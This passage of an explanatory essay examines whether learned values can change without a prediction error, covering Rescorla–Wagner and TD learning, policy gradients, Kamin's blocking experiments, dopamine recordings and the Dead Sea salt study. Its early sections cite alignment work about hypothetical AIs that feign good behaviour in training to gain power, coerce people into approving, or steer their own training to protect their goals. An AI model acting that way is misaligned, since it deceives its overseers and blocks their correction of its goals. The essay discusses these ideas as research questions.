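# Whether Learned Values Can Change Without a Prediction Error

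## What a prediction error is and what counts as a change in value

A prediction error is the difference between what happened and what a learner predicted. Most theories of reward learning, for animals and for machines, treat this difference as the cause of learning. An animal or a program estimates how much reward will follow a cue, a situation or an action, and revises the estimate when the reward is larger or smaller. When the reward matches the estimate, the estimate doesn't change. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this idea as an equation in 1972 to account for conditioning experiments. Computer scientists later used a similar equation in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

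The idea also matters to researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them. If a fully predicted reward produces no learning, then once a system predicts its rewards perfectly, further training on the same rewards would not change its goals. That would help a developer who had instilled the right goals early, but a developer who discovered a wrong goal late could not correct it with more of the same training.

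### Why goals might stay fixed, and why they might not

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, discusses the "crystallization hypothesis" that a model's goals at some point stop changing under further training. Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt it. An example elsewhere in the report helps show how a goal could change even under a constant reward. A program is rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The goals "maximise coins in the next ten minutes" and "maximise coins over all time" may earn exactly the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to replace either with the other. But gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal weights in small steps, may favour one goal for other reasons, such as simplicity. A perfectly predicted reward would therefore remove one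 pressure on the goal but could leave others.

Steven Byrnes expects goals to keep changing by default. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers a hypothetical future AI that learns roughly as a brain does, with two learning algorithms. One learns how the world works, and the other updates the AI's desires from reward. The longer the second runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including its loopholes. For example, if human approval counts towards reward, the AI may learn to coerce people into approving. Byrnes asks whether developers could stop updating the desires at some point. He thinks the crudest version, setting the learning rate to zero after a fixed time, would fail, and that more selective pauses would replace one set of alignment problems with another.

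Learning stops when either the learning rate or the prediction error is zero. If the learning rate is zero, a learned desire would remain even if the reward disappeared, whereas a zero error with a positive learning rate preserves the desire only while the reward keeps arriving as predicted.

A goal can also survive training when neither condition holds. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* tells a deliberately speculative story about an AI that developers reward for reaching diamonds. Every reward arrives near a diamond, so each one strengthens the AI's existing concern for diamonds. Later the AI understands its own training well enough to avoid experiences that would weaken that concern. Its goal is stable throughout, even though the AI keeps learning for much of the story. A goal that outlasts training is therefore poor evidence that the rewards were fully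 predicted.

### The two learning rules

The Rescorla–Wagner model describes how cues come to predict an outcome. Navarro, in *RW1972*, sets out its two steps, which for a single outcome look like this:

e = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … 

Δvᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − e)

Here vᵢ is the strength of the association between cue i and the outcome, and xᵢ is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The expectation e is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The symbol λ stands for the largest association that the outcome can support, in practice the size of the reward. The rates α and β set how fast the learner learns about the cue and about the outcome. The term in brackets is the prediction error. The model uses the same error to update the strength of every cue present on a trial, because it subtracts their joint prediction from the outcome.

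The review *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* ranks the model as the most influential theory of associative learning to come out of animal research in 25 years, and lists its failures alongside its successes. The model is a benchmark with known failures, so an experiment that contradicts it is not surprising.

Rescorla and Wagner treated a trial as one event. Reinforcement learning has to deal with sequences, in which a move now may pay off much later, and for this it uses the temporal-difference (TD) rule. In the notation used here, the version in Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reads:

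δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

V(s) is the learner's stored estimate of future reward from the present state s. The learner receives reward r and arrives in the next state, s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α is the learning rate. The TD error δ is the difference between V(s) and a better-informed estimate made from r and the value of s′. Murphy notes that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is the special case in which γ is zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the learner raises the value after a positive error, lowers it after a negative one, and makes no update when the error is zero.

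Suppose one cue, a tone, is followed by one reward, a food pellet worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. Nothing follows the pellet, so V(s′) is zero and the error at the pellet is the reward minus the value of the tone.

| Trial | Value of the tone before | Reward | TD error at the reward | Value of the tone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
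| 4 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 11 (no pellet) | 0.999 | 0 | −0.999 | 0.500 |

The error halves on each rewarded trial. It never reaches zero, but after ten trials it is below one thousandth of its initial size and the value has practically stopped changing.

On trial 11 no pellet arrives, and the value falls by half in one step. Starkweather and Uchida explain how a missing reward produces a negative error in their account of dopamine neurons, brain cells whose firing resembles the TD error. Before learning, the only positive error occurs at the reward. After learning, a positive error occurs when the cue starts, because the animal could not predict the cue. At the time of the reward, the animal's prediction drops to zero because it expects nothing more. This drop alone would produce a negative error, but the reward cancels it. When the experimenter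 withholds the reward, the negative error remains.

So the predicted pellet maintains the tone's value without changing it. If the pellets stopped for good, the value would halve on every trial until almost none remained. Likewise, for an AI system trained under this rule, continuing to give rewards it fully predicts is different from ending the training, and very different from continuing the training without rewards.

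The TD error can be large, and change a value, even when the reward is unsurprising. Murphy gives an example using Q-learning, a form of TD learning that stores a value for each action in each state. A program moves along three squares towards an exit that gives a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. In the first episode it leaves through the exit, and the value of that last move rises to 1. In the second episode it steps from the middle square to the last one. This step gives no reward, like every earlier step between squares, but its value rises from 0 to 0.9 because it leads to a square that the program now values at 1. In the third episode, the value of the step onto the middle square rises to 0.81 for the same reason.

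The standard meaning of temporal difference (TD) error is the target minus the old estimate. In a table with one entry per state, it also equals the change in the entry divided by the learning rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) shows that these two quantities can differ when a program computes its values from shared weights. In the simplest such system, a linear one that learns from one experience at a time, the change in value divided by the learning rate equals the TD error multiplied by the squared length of the vector that describes the situation. Neural networks have no such simple conversion, so the TD error alone does not give the size of the resulting change in a network's output. In tests on a pendulum-balancing task and the Atari game *Breakout*, the gap between the two quantities was wider for the more nonlinear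 networks and narrowed as learning converged.

### Zero error on every trial, and zero error on average

The pellet arrived every time, so the learner could predict each trial exactly. Most rewards are less regular. Suppose the tone brings a reward of 1 on half the trials, at random, and nothing on the other half. The best estimate is V = 0.5, and a learner that holds it has nothing more to learn about the tone. Its errors average zero, but every trial still produces one because the reward is always 1 or 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, a rewarded trial produces an error of +0.5 and raises V to 0.55, while an unrewarded trial produces an error of −0.5 and lowers V to 0.45.

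University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* makes the same observation about a fox that hunts for mice under rocks. When the reward is uncertain, each encounter brings a new error, so the fox's values keep fluctuating. Under the rule, if the reward has variance σ², the value fluctuates with a long-run variance of ασ²/(2 − α). In the coin-flip case, where σ² is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.11 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.04 at a learning rate of 0.01. At the higher rate, three rewarded trials in a row, which happen one time in eight, raise V from 0.5 to 0.64. If the learner could also choose a guaranteed reward of 0.6, it would now prefer the tone, although nothing about the tone had changed.

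The wobble doesn't consistently raise or lower the estimate, and a learner can eliminate it by lowering its learning rate over time. Murphy notes that the proof that tabular Q-learning converges on the correct values requires a learning rate that decays appropriately. A learner with a fixed rate has no such guarantee, even if its estimate is accurate on average.

Systems that learn from many experiences at once, as neural networks usually do, can have an average prediction error of zero even when the individual errors are not zero. For example, errors of +0.5 and −0.5 in a batch of two experiences average to zero. Rojas and Lee's batch equation for a linear system implies that the two resulting weight adjustments cancel only if the network represents both situations in the same way. Otherwise, the weights change despite the mean error of zero. The description "the rewards were fully predicted"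 is therefore too imprecise to establish whether learning should have stopped.

### Policy, baseline and advantage

The learner described so far adjusts estimates, but many reinforcement-learning systems, including many that train language models, adjust behaviour directly. They change a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability that an agent chooses action a in situation s. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one. To classify results as good or bad, the method needs a baseline, b(s), which is an expected reward that it subtracts from the actual reward before updating the policy.

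*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names the state value as the most important choice of baseline and defines the advantage of an action from it:

b(s) = V(s)

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions that the policy might take there. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. The average update to the policy's parameters θ follows the gradient

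∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s) · A(s,a)]

where J is the expected reward, E denotes an average over the agent's experience, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more likely. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the action up, a negative one pushes it down, and an advantage near zero leaves it about where it was.

The baseline's accuracy does not affect the agent's average update, even though the baseline looks like a prediction. As Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the average of b(s)∇ log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is zero. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so reinforcing every action by the same amount has no net effect on average. A good baseline does make the individual updates less noisy.

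A game in *Scheming AIs* shows both effects. Each day an agent either keeps 1 unit of reward or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. On a day that follows a gift (a good day), keeping pays 11 and giving pays 10. On any other day (a bad day), keeping pays 1 and giving pays 0. Suppose the agent keeps and gives equally often. If it can tell which kind of day it is, its baseline is 10.5 on good days and 0.5 on bad days, so keeping always has an advantage of +0.5 and giving always has an advantage of −0.5. If it cannot tell, and good and bad days are equally common, its baseline is 5.5 every day. Giving on a good day then has an advantage of +4.5, so that update strengthens the worse action. Giving on a bad day has an advantage of −5.5, so giving still averages −0.5.

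The calculation assumes that the agent's choices don't affect which days are good. In the game, they do. Carlsmith says he is unsure of the details, but suggests that these windfalls might reinforce whatever policy led to the good days, at least at first. The same reward can be fully expected or a large surprise, depending on what information went into the baseline.

Many systems learn a stored value and a policy together. As Lambert's textbook explains, they use the TD error of the learned value function to estimate the advantage, so the same error can both correct V(s) and shift π(a|s). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* stresses that these are separate training objectives. Because V(s) averages over actions, a learner with an exact value for every action can still have nonzero advantages that change its policy.

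### Three things that go by the name of value

Researchers use "value" to mean at least three things, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether values can change without a prediction error comes from switching between these meanings.

The V in the learning rules is a stored value, a learned estimate of future reward that stays in memory and changes only through learning. Byrnes gives the example of a person who tries a new activity, finds it very pleasant and afterwards wants to do it again.

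A policy is a tendency to act, and it need not contain any estimate of reward. An agent may come to choose an action more often without any stored record that the action brings high reward. Observers who see only behaviour are likely to say that the agent has come to value the action more, but they cannot tell whether an estimate of reward has changed or only the tendency to act.

Current valuation is how attractive something is to the agent now. The agent may work it out on the spot from what it knows and needs. A commuter who walks past a bakery each morning loses interest in that route as soon as she hears that the bakery has closed. Her belief changed before she walked the route again, so no reward fell short of a prediction. Byrnes's essay makes the same distinction, noting that learning a fact about the world doesn't change desires but can change decisions, because decisions depend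 on expected consequences as well as on what the agent finds good or bad.

An agent's stored value for something can differ from its current valuation of it. Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, propose that this happens routinely in the brain. In their theory, the target of the prediction error includes values that the brain infers from a model of the world, but the prediction subtracted from that target does not. If they are right, a revised inference could produce a prediction error before any reward has arrived or failed to arrive, and that error would then update the stored value.

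Reinforcement can strengthen a behaviour while the agent's current valuation counts against it. A forum post by peligrietzer gives the example of someone who takes ketamine before studying mathematics. The drug is rewarding, so the experience directly reinforces taking it. But the person also learns how it affects other things they care about, and ends up disposed overall against taking it again. Peligrietzer argues that reinforcement works gradually while a new belief can affect choices at once, which gives an agent some basic protection against a single rewarding experiment rewriting its goals. The example is an illustration without measurements, but it shows that knowing which behaviour a reward strengthened is not enough to predict what the agent will choose next.

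### Four questions for each case

In each of the eight cases below, the outcome was in some sense already predicted, and something called a value either changed or might have been expected to change. The same four questions apply to every case.

1. Which prediction was correct? A learner may predict the reward on each trial, the average reward over many trials, the reward for a situation or the reward for a particular action. It can be right about one of these and wrong about another, like the agent that knows the average day's reward and is surprised every day.

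2. Did some other error remain? The TD error can persist when the reward on a step is exactly as expected, as on Murphy's middle square. Other candidates have nothing to do with the amount of reward. A state prediction error is surprise about which event or situation comes next. An action prediction error is the difference between the action that the agent took and how strongly its past behaviour in the situation pointed to that action.

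3. What changed: a stored value, a policy or only the current valuation? Behaviour seldom answers this by itself, so the design of the experiment, or access to the learner's internal workings, has to do so.

4. Did the change last? An animal that wants a food while it is hungry and ignores it after a meal has undergone revaluation, a change in how much it wants something after the outcome has become better or worse for it, and the next missed meal will reverse that. Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent pursues, whether or not anyone intended it; shard theory, the framework behind Turner's diamond story, defines it more narrowly as reinforcement substantially shifting the balance of power among an agent's learned motivations. The coin-flip learner falls short of either description. Its stored value really does change on every trial, and the next few trials are as likely to undo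 the change as to extend it.

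## Blocking, where a cue is added to an already predicted reward

Blocking is the textbook evidence that an animal learns from an outcome only when the outcome surprises it. An experimenter teaches an animal that one cue predicts an outcome, then presents that cue together with a second one before the same outcome. The outcome now follows the new cue as reliably as the old one, but the animal learns little or nothing about the new cue. The usual explanation is that the old cue already predicted the outcome, so there was no prediction error from which to learn about the new one.

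### Kamin's rats

The psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated blocking at McMaster University in the 1960s. His paper *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967) describes hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. Four times in each daily session, a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock. A rat that expects the shock presses less while the cue is on. Kamin measured this with a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the cue, so lower ratios indicate stronger learning.

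The cues were a noise, a light, or both together (the compound). Rats that had eight shocked trials with the compound and no earlier training strongly feared the light when it later came on alone, with a median ratio of 0.05. Other rats had sixteen shocked trials with the noise before the same eight compound trials, and their ratio for the light was 0.45. Rats that had heard the noise 24 times and had never seen the light scored 0.44, so by this measure the pretrained rats had learned nothing about the light from its eight pairings with shock.

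The outcome was a shock rather than a reward, but the same learning rules apply to both, and Kamin notes that his colleague H. M. Jenkins got very similar results with pigeons working for food. In a companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin swapped the roles of light and noise and found the same pattern. Tripling the number of compound trials did not help the rats learn about the light. Blocking was partial when the rats had only four noise trials beforehand. When he played the noise twelve times without shock before the compound trials, the rats stopped fearing it and then learned about the light normally.

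The Rescorla–Wagner rule reproduces most of this. If the learning rate αβ is 0.3 for both cues and λ, the strength that the shock can support, is 1, then the noise has a strength of 1 − 0.7ⁿ after n trials, or 0.997 after sixteen. When the light is added, the expectation e is 0.997 + 0, so the error is only 0.003. The light gains 0.001 on that trial and never exceeds 0.002. Without the noise training, the error on the first compound trial is 1 and each cue gains 0.3. After eight trials, each has a strength of about 0.5.

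| Training before the test of the light | Strength of the light under the rule | Ratio that Kamin measured |
|---|---|---|
| 8 compound | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 noise, then 8 compound | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 16 noise, then 8 compound | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| 16 noise, then 24 compound | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| 24 noise | 0 | 0.44 |
| 16 noise with a weak shock, then 8 compound with a strong shock | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 compound, then 16 noise | 0.50 | 0.25 |

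The two columns use different scales, so only the order of the values can be compared. The rule gets that order roughly right except in the last row, which is discussed further under backward blocking. The row with two shock strengths shows unblocking, the return of learning when the outcome changes. Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he introduced the light. If the stronger shock doubles λ from 1 to 2, the error on the first compound trial is again about 1. The strong shock alone does not explain the result, because rats that received it from the start scored 0.36, which did not differ significantly from the ordinary blocked group.

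Kamin's rats noticed the added light, at least on the first compound trial, although he had first suspected that the trained noise held their attention too completely for that. In 153 rats given sixteen noise trials, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 when the light first appeared, before the rats could learn from the shock that the light made no difference. If Kamin then withheld the shock, a single such trial was enough for the rats to distinguish the compound from the noise, so they could learn about the light when it predicted something new.

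Kamin also varied the timing of the noise. He taught rats to fear the noise, then paired the light with shock and added a five-second burst of the noise. The burst slowed learning about the light if it came in the five seconds before the shock, but had no effect if it came in the first five seconds of the light. This fits the temporal-difference version of the rule, in which learning depends on the prediction at the moment the outcome arrives.

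When Kamin retrained blocked rats with the light alone, they learned slightly faster than rats that had never seen it, with median ratios of 0.28 and 0.38 over four trials. Rats given only one compound trial also scored 0.28, so all the detectable learning had happened on the first compound trial. Kamin suggested that the unfamiliar light had briefly weakened the rats' expectation of the shock, which made it a little surprising. He admitted that this argument was circular, since he inferred the surprise from the behaviour it was meant to explain. The Rescorla–Wagner sum does not produce the effect, because adding a cue of strength zero leaves the expectation unchanged.

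### Dopamine neurons during blocking

Behaviour alone cannot show that a brain computes a prediction error. The best-known evidence that it does comes from recordings of dopamine neurons in macaques, which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked to temporal-difference (TD) theory in 1997. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons in those experiments fired in a pattern that closely followed the TD error, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward came.

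In those recordings, a neuron that came to respond to a cue could have been tracking either how well the cue predicted reward or how often the two had been paired, since both increase as an animal learns. Blocking separates these possibilities. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, showed two macaques a picture, A, that came before fruit juice and another, B, that did not. They then showed A together with a new picture, X, and B together with a new picture, Y, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y were thus paired with juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only when it followed B and Y together.

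When the experimenters later showed the new pictures alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 milliseconds after X. The neurons followed the same pattern. Early in the training with pairs, 19 of 38 neurons responded to the juice after B and Y, and 9 did after A and X. Afterwards, 39 of 85 neurons responded only to Y, 16 responded to both Y and X, and none responded only to X. Most of the 16 had also responded to B before it had ever come with juice, so Waelti and colleagues attributed the responses to X to its resemblance to rewarded pictures.

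If X did not predict juice, withholding juice after X should have produced no negative prediction error. One of the 85 neurons fired less when no juice followed X, compared with 30 when no juice followed Y. The monkeys looked at all four pictures, so they had not simply overlooked X.

This is still a correlation. According to the review *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, so was nearly all the evidence from before experimenters could control dopamine neurons precisely. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) supplied the missing error artificially, using genetically modified rats whose dopamine neurons they could activate with light through an optical fibre. Over 14 or 15 sessions, the rats learned that a sound meant they could collect sugar water at a port. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound,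 and the rats received a one-second burst of stimulation with each delivery of sugar water. One control group received the same stimulation between trials. Another received the same laser light but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to it.

A day later, the experimenters presented the lamp alone, without stimulation. On the first test trial, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar water spent more time at the port than either control group. The effect was brief, and over all three test trials the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). In a companion experiment, which gave stronger results, Steinberg and colleagues withheld the expected sugar water and stimulated the rats when it should have arrived. The stimulation slowed the loss of the rats' response to the cue, and the difference remained the next day, when the rats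 received no stimulation.

The stimulation could have worked by making the sugar water more rewarding, just as Kamin's stronger shock made the outcome worse. To test this, the experimenters paired stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water that the rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, however, describes an experiment in monkeys that added dopamine stimulation to the juice that followed one picture but not another. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the picture followed by stimulation.

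Steinberg and colleagues found that a burst of dopamine activity can restore blocked learning, but their test does not show what the rats learned. A rat may go to the port because the lamp has acquired a stored value of its own or because the lamp makes it expect sugar water. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments designed to separate these explanations. In all three, cues that came before the dopamine stimulation became associated with the events that followed, including neutral ones, but did not acquire value themselves. If that holds generally, the signal missing in blocking is an error signal, but "reward prediction error" may describe it too narrowly.

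### Explaining away

Another explanation for why the rat ignores the light involves no running total of strengths. Schoenbaum, Esber and Iordanova (2013) give an everyday example in *Dopamine signals mimic reward prediction errors*. Dark clouds and umbrellas both accompany rain, but rain sometimes comes with clouds and no umbrellas. Someone who notices this credits the clouds for the rain and stops crediting the umbrellas.

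Probability theory makes this precise. Suppose a learner thinks that the noise and the light each have a 20 per cent chance of being a cause of shock, independently of each other, that a real cause always works, and that shocks never come without one. A shock then follows the compound. At least one of the two must be a cause, and the probability that the light is one rises to

0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.56

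Next the learner finds that the noise alone brings a shock. The noise now accounts for the earlier shock, so the probability that the light is a cause falls back to its starting value of 0.2, an effect called explaining away. The probability does not drop to zero, because the learner has found no evidence against the idea that the light is a cause.

If the learner first finds out that the noise brings a shock, the compound trial leaves the light at 0.2, which is blocking. The order of the evidence does not affect the final estimate. A learner that reasons this way should therefore show the effect in reverse, lowering its estimate for the light when the noise alone is later followed by a shock.

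### Backward blocking and the Kalman filter

Psychologists have reported this reversed effect, called backward blocking, mainly in people making causal judgments. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce it, because the rule updates only the cues that are present, and the light is absent during the noise trials.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, can produce it. It keeps an estimated weight for each cue, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does, and also a record of how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. Gershman (2017) proposes something similar for the dopamine system, which on this view learns a probability distribution over future reward and not a single number. For fixed true weights, the filter works like this:

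k = Cx / (xᵀCx + σ²)

w ← w + k(r − xᵀw)

C ← C − kxᵀC

Here w is the list of weights, x has a 1 for each cue that is present, r is the outcome and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. The table C holds the variances of the weights and the covariances between them. The term in brackets is the ordinary prediction error, and k gives each cue its own learning rate.

Both weights start at 0 and both variances at 1, with no covariance and σ² = 1. On the first trial the compound brings an outcome of 1. The error is 1 and k is ⅓ for each cue, so both weights rise to 0.33. Each variance falls to 0.67, and the covariance becomes −0.33 because the trial gave information about the sum of the two weights but none about how to divide it. A higher weight for the noise cue would therefore imply a lower weight for the light.

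On the second trial, the noise alone is followed by the same outcome. The filter predicted 0.33, so the error is 0.67. The learning rate is now 0.4 for the noise and, because of the negative covariance, −0.2 for the absent light. The noise's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.60, and the light's falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Running the two trials in the opposite order gives the same final weights.

So a stored value can change even when its cue is absent and no outcome has contradicted it. The change still depends on a prediction error, in this case about the noise. If the noise had been followed by exactly the predicted 0.33, neither weight would have moved. The filter's uncertainty would still have changed, because the update to C contains no error term. A perfectly predicted outcome makes the learner more certain, which alters how far the next prediction error will move each weight.

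Unlike this filter, Kamin's rats were affected by the order of training. The last row of the table above is a backward-blocking design, with eight compound trials and then sixteen with the noise. Given those trials, the filter lowers the weight of the light from 0.47 to 0.05, the same value it reaches when the noise comes first. In the rats, the ratio for the light was 0.25 when the noise training came second and 0.45 when it came first. Even the rise in the ratio from 0.05 to 0.25 was not clear evidence of backward blocking, because Kamin's control groups showed that the four days between the last compound trial and the test could account for it. A filter that allows weights to drift over time would predict a weaker backward effect, because the extra uncertainty dilutes the covariance.

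### The failed replications

Kamin called blocking robust and easy to reproduce, and by the time of his companion report he had tested more than a thousand rats in over a hundred groups. In 2016 Maes and colleagues challenged this claim, reporting 15 failures to replicate blocking. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, recounts the dispute that followed. Soto replied that the failures had conceptual and methodological problems. Maes and colleagues conceded some points of interpretation but maintained that the failures were meaningful. Seraganian sides with Kamin and objects to Maes and colleagues' choice of cues, use of several test trials, and reliance on a single control procedure.

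Kamin's original report gives some support to the objection about cues, because he thought blocking probably required two cues of similar potency, with no transfer of learning from one to the other. The number of test trials can also affect the result. When Steinberg and colleagues ran a blocking experiment without stimulation, the blocked rats and the controls did not differ significantly on the first test trial (p = 0.095) but differed clearly over all three (p = 0.003). In their stimulation experiment, the first trial gave the clearer result.

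The size of the effect also varies. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations and not by failure* reports an experiment in which 200 people estimated how likely various foods were to cause an allergy. They rated the blocked foods at 0.55 on average and the comparison foods at 0.61, a real but very small difference (d = 0.15).

A failure to find blocking does not by itself refute the error rule. If the compound seems like a new event to the animal, the expectation attached to the noise may not carry over, and the outcome will then be surprising. But a defender of the rule could use this explanation to dismiss any failure, so a fair test needs separate evidence that the animal expected the outcome on the compound trials. Waelti and colleagues had such evidence. Their monkeys kept licking before the juice when X was added to A, and most of the neurons did not respond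 to the juice. Fifteen failures are a good reason to doubt that blocking is as dependable as textbooks suggest, but they do not invalidate results like these.

### Hidden learning and lost attention

Some psychologists accept that blocking occurs but explain it without a shared prediction error. According to the comparator hypothesis, associated with Ralph Miller, the rat does store an association between the light and the shock. At the test it compares the light with the noise, and because the noise is the better predictor, the rat shows no fear of the light. On this view, blocking affects how the rat currently values the light without changing the stored association.

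If so, weakening the noise after training should reveal the rat's hidden fear of the light. Kamin tested this by giving rats four noise trials, eight compound trials and then twelve presentations of the noise without shock, but they still showed no fear of the light. This result is hard to reconcile with the Kalman filter too, which would raise the light's weight from 0.15 to 0.65 in the same circumstances. However, twelve presentations may have been too few. They had nearly eliminated fear of the noise in rats that had received only four pairings of noise and shock, whereas these rats had received twelve.

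Attention theories explain blocking differently. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend less to a cue that predicts an outcome no better than the other cues present. In his theory each cue has its own prediction error, so the light's error is large throughout the compound trials, but the rat fails to learn about the light because it has stopped attending to it. In Pearce and Hall's (1980) model, attention to a cue instead depends on the absolute size of the prediction error on the previous trial, and the cue gains strength in proportion to that attention and the intensity of the outcome.

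The direction of the dopamine response is evidence against treating it as a pure attention signal. An absolute error is positive whether an outcome is better or worse than expected, but the neurons that Waelti and colleagues recorded fired more when the outcome was better and less when it was worse. The stimulation experiment is harder to interpret because, over four days of training, a burst of dopamine activity on one trial might have made the rats attend more closely to the lamp on the next. The control group stimulated between trials rules out a general increase in alertness, but not an increase in attention to that lamp.

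Pearce and Hall's model explains the learning on Kamin's first compound trial. The light is new, so it receives attention and gains strength, even if the noise predicts the shock perfectly. After that trial, the absence of surprise reduces attention to the light and learning stops. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain the same result only if the rat's expectation of shock dipped, and the rise in the ratio from 0.02 to 0.15 suggests that it did. Kamin also found that an unexpected second shock, five seconds after the usual one, let rats learn about the light, although the extra shock did not speed up learning in untrained rats. He could not tell whether it had strengthened learning about the light that had just gone off or had alerted the rats to later trials. He proposed giving the extra shock after a single compound trial, so that any gain would have to come from strengthened learning about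 the light that had already gone off.

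## The Dead Sea salt experiment, where a disliked cue becomes attractive at once

The Dead Sea salt experiment differs from blocking because the cue stays the same and a change in the animal's body makes a disgusting outcome desirable. Rats that had always avoided a cue for intensely salty water approached it the first time they encountered it while in need of salt. They had not yet tasted the salty water in that state, so nothing had turned out better than they predicted.

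### The lever and the salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 female rats in a chamber where a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound just before a tube implanted in the rat's mouth delivered a 9 per cent sodium chloride solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Pressing the lever had no effect. A second lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came out before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

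Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so these rats had never been short of it. Robinson and Berridge injected them with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that mimic the signals of sodium deficiency and produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. They then presented the levers without delivering any salt or sugar. They counted each rat's approaches, sniffs and nibbles in slow-motion video and subtracted its acts of avoidance.

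The rats approached, sniffed and gnawed the salt lever the first time it appeared that day (p = 0.001). They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general. Robinson and Berridge allow that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat another lever as attractive.

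Later that day, the experimenters delivered salt after the lever again. The rats licked their lips and paws, as rats do when they taste something pleasant, about 40 times as often as on any previous day. But the lever became no more attractive than it had been before they tasted the salt. That night the rats drank 20.7 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 in their normal state, which confirmed that the drugs had worked.

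When Robinson and Berridge tested the rats five days later, with their sodium restored, the lever had lost much of its attraction. The rats had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the day of the appetite test. But they had free access to salt while they recovered, so they could have learned that it was becoming less pleasant. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence for an immediate effect of bodily state than the rats' first approach to the lever.

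The experimenters stained brain tissue from another 21 rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. Rats that saw the salt lever while short of salt had far more Fos than untreated rats in several regions that process reward, including the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons. Salt appetite alone raised Fos less, and in fewer regions. Robinson and Berridge list no group that saw the lever in a normal state, so the Fos counts alone do not show that the larger increase required both the lever and the appetite.

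### Why a stored value would have kept the rats away

Suppose the disgusting salt is worth −1 and training has brought the lever's stored value to −1. The injection changes the state of the rat's body, but the TD rule has no term for that state, so the stored value is still −1 on the first test trial. Under this rule, the rat should retreat. The lever's sudden appearance does produce a prediction error, but the error is negative because the lever predicts something bad.

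When no salt follows the lever, the prediction error is 0 − (−1) = +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's value rises to −0.5, then to −0.25, and continues towards zero. A rat that learned this way would gradually lose its fear of the lever without ever being drawn to it. To become attracted to the lever, the rat would have to taste the salt again and enjoy it. If the salt were now worth +1, the first pairing would raise the lever's value from −1 to 0, and the second to 0.5.

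Giving the learner information about its body does not solve the problem. It could store separate values for the lever with and without enough salt, but it has never been short of salt. The value for salt shortage would therefore start at zero, or near −1 if the learner generalised from the other value. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, make the general point that a model-free learner stores how good things have been, but not which outcomes made them good. When the body changes, it cannot tell which stored values to revise, or in which direction.

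### Rescaling the value of a cue

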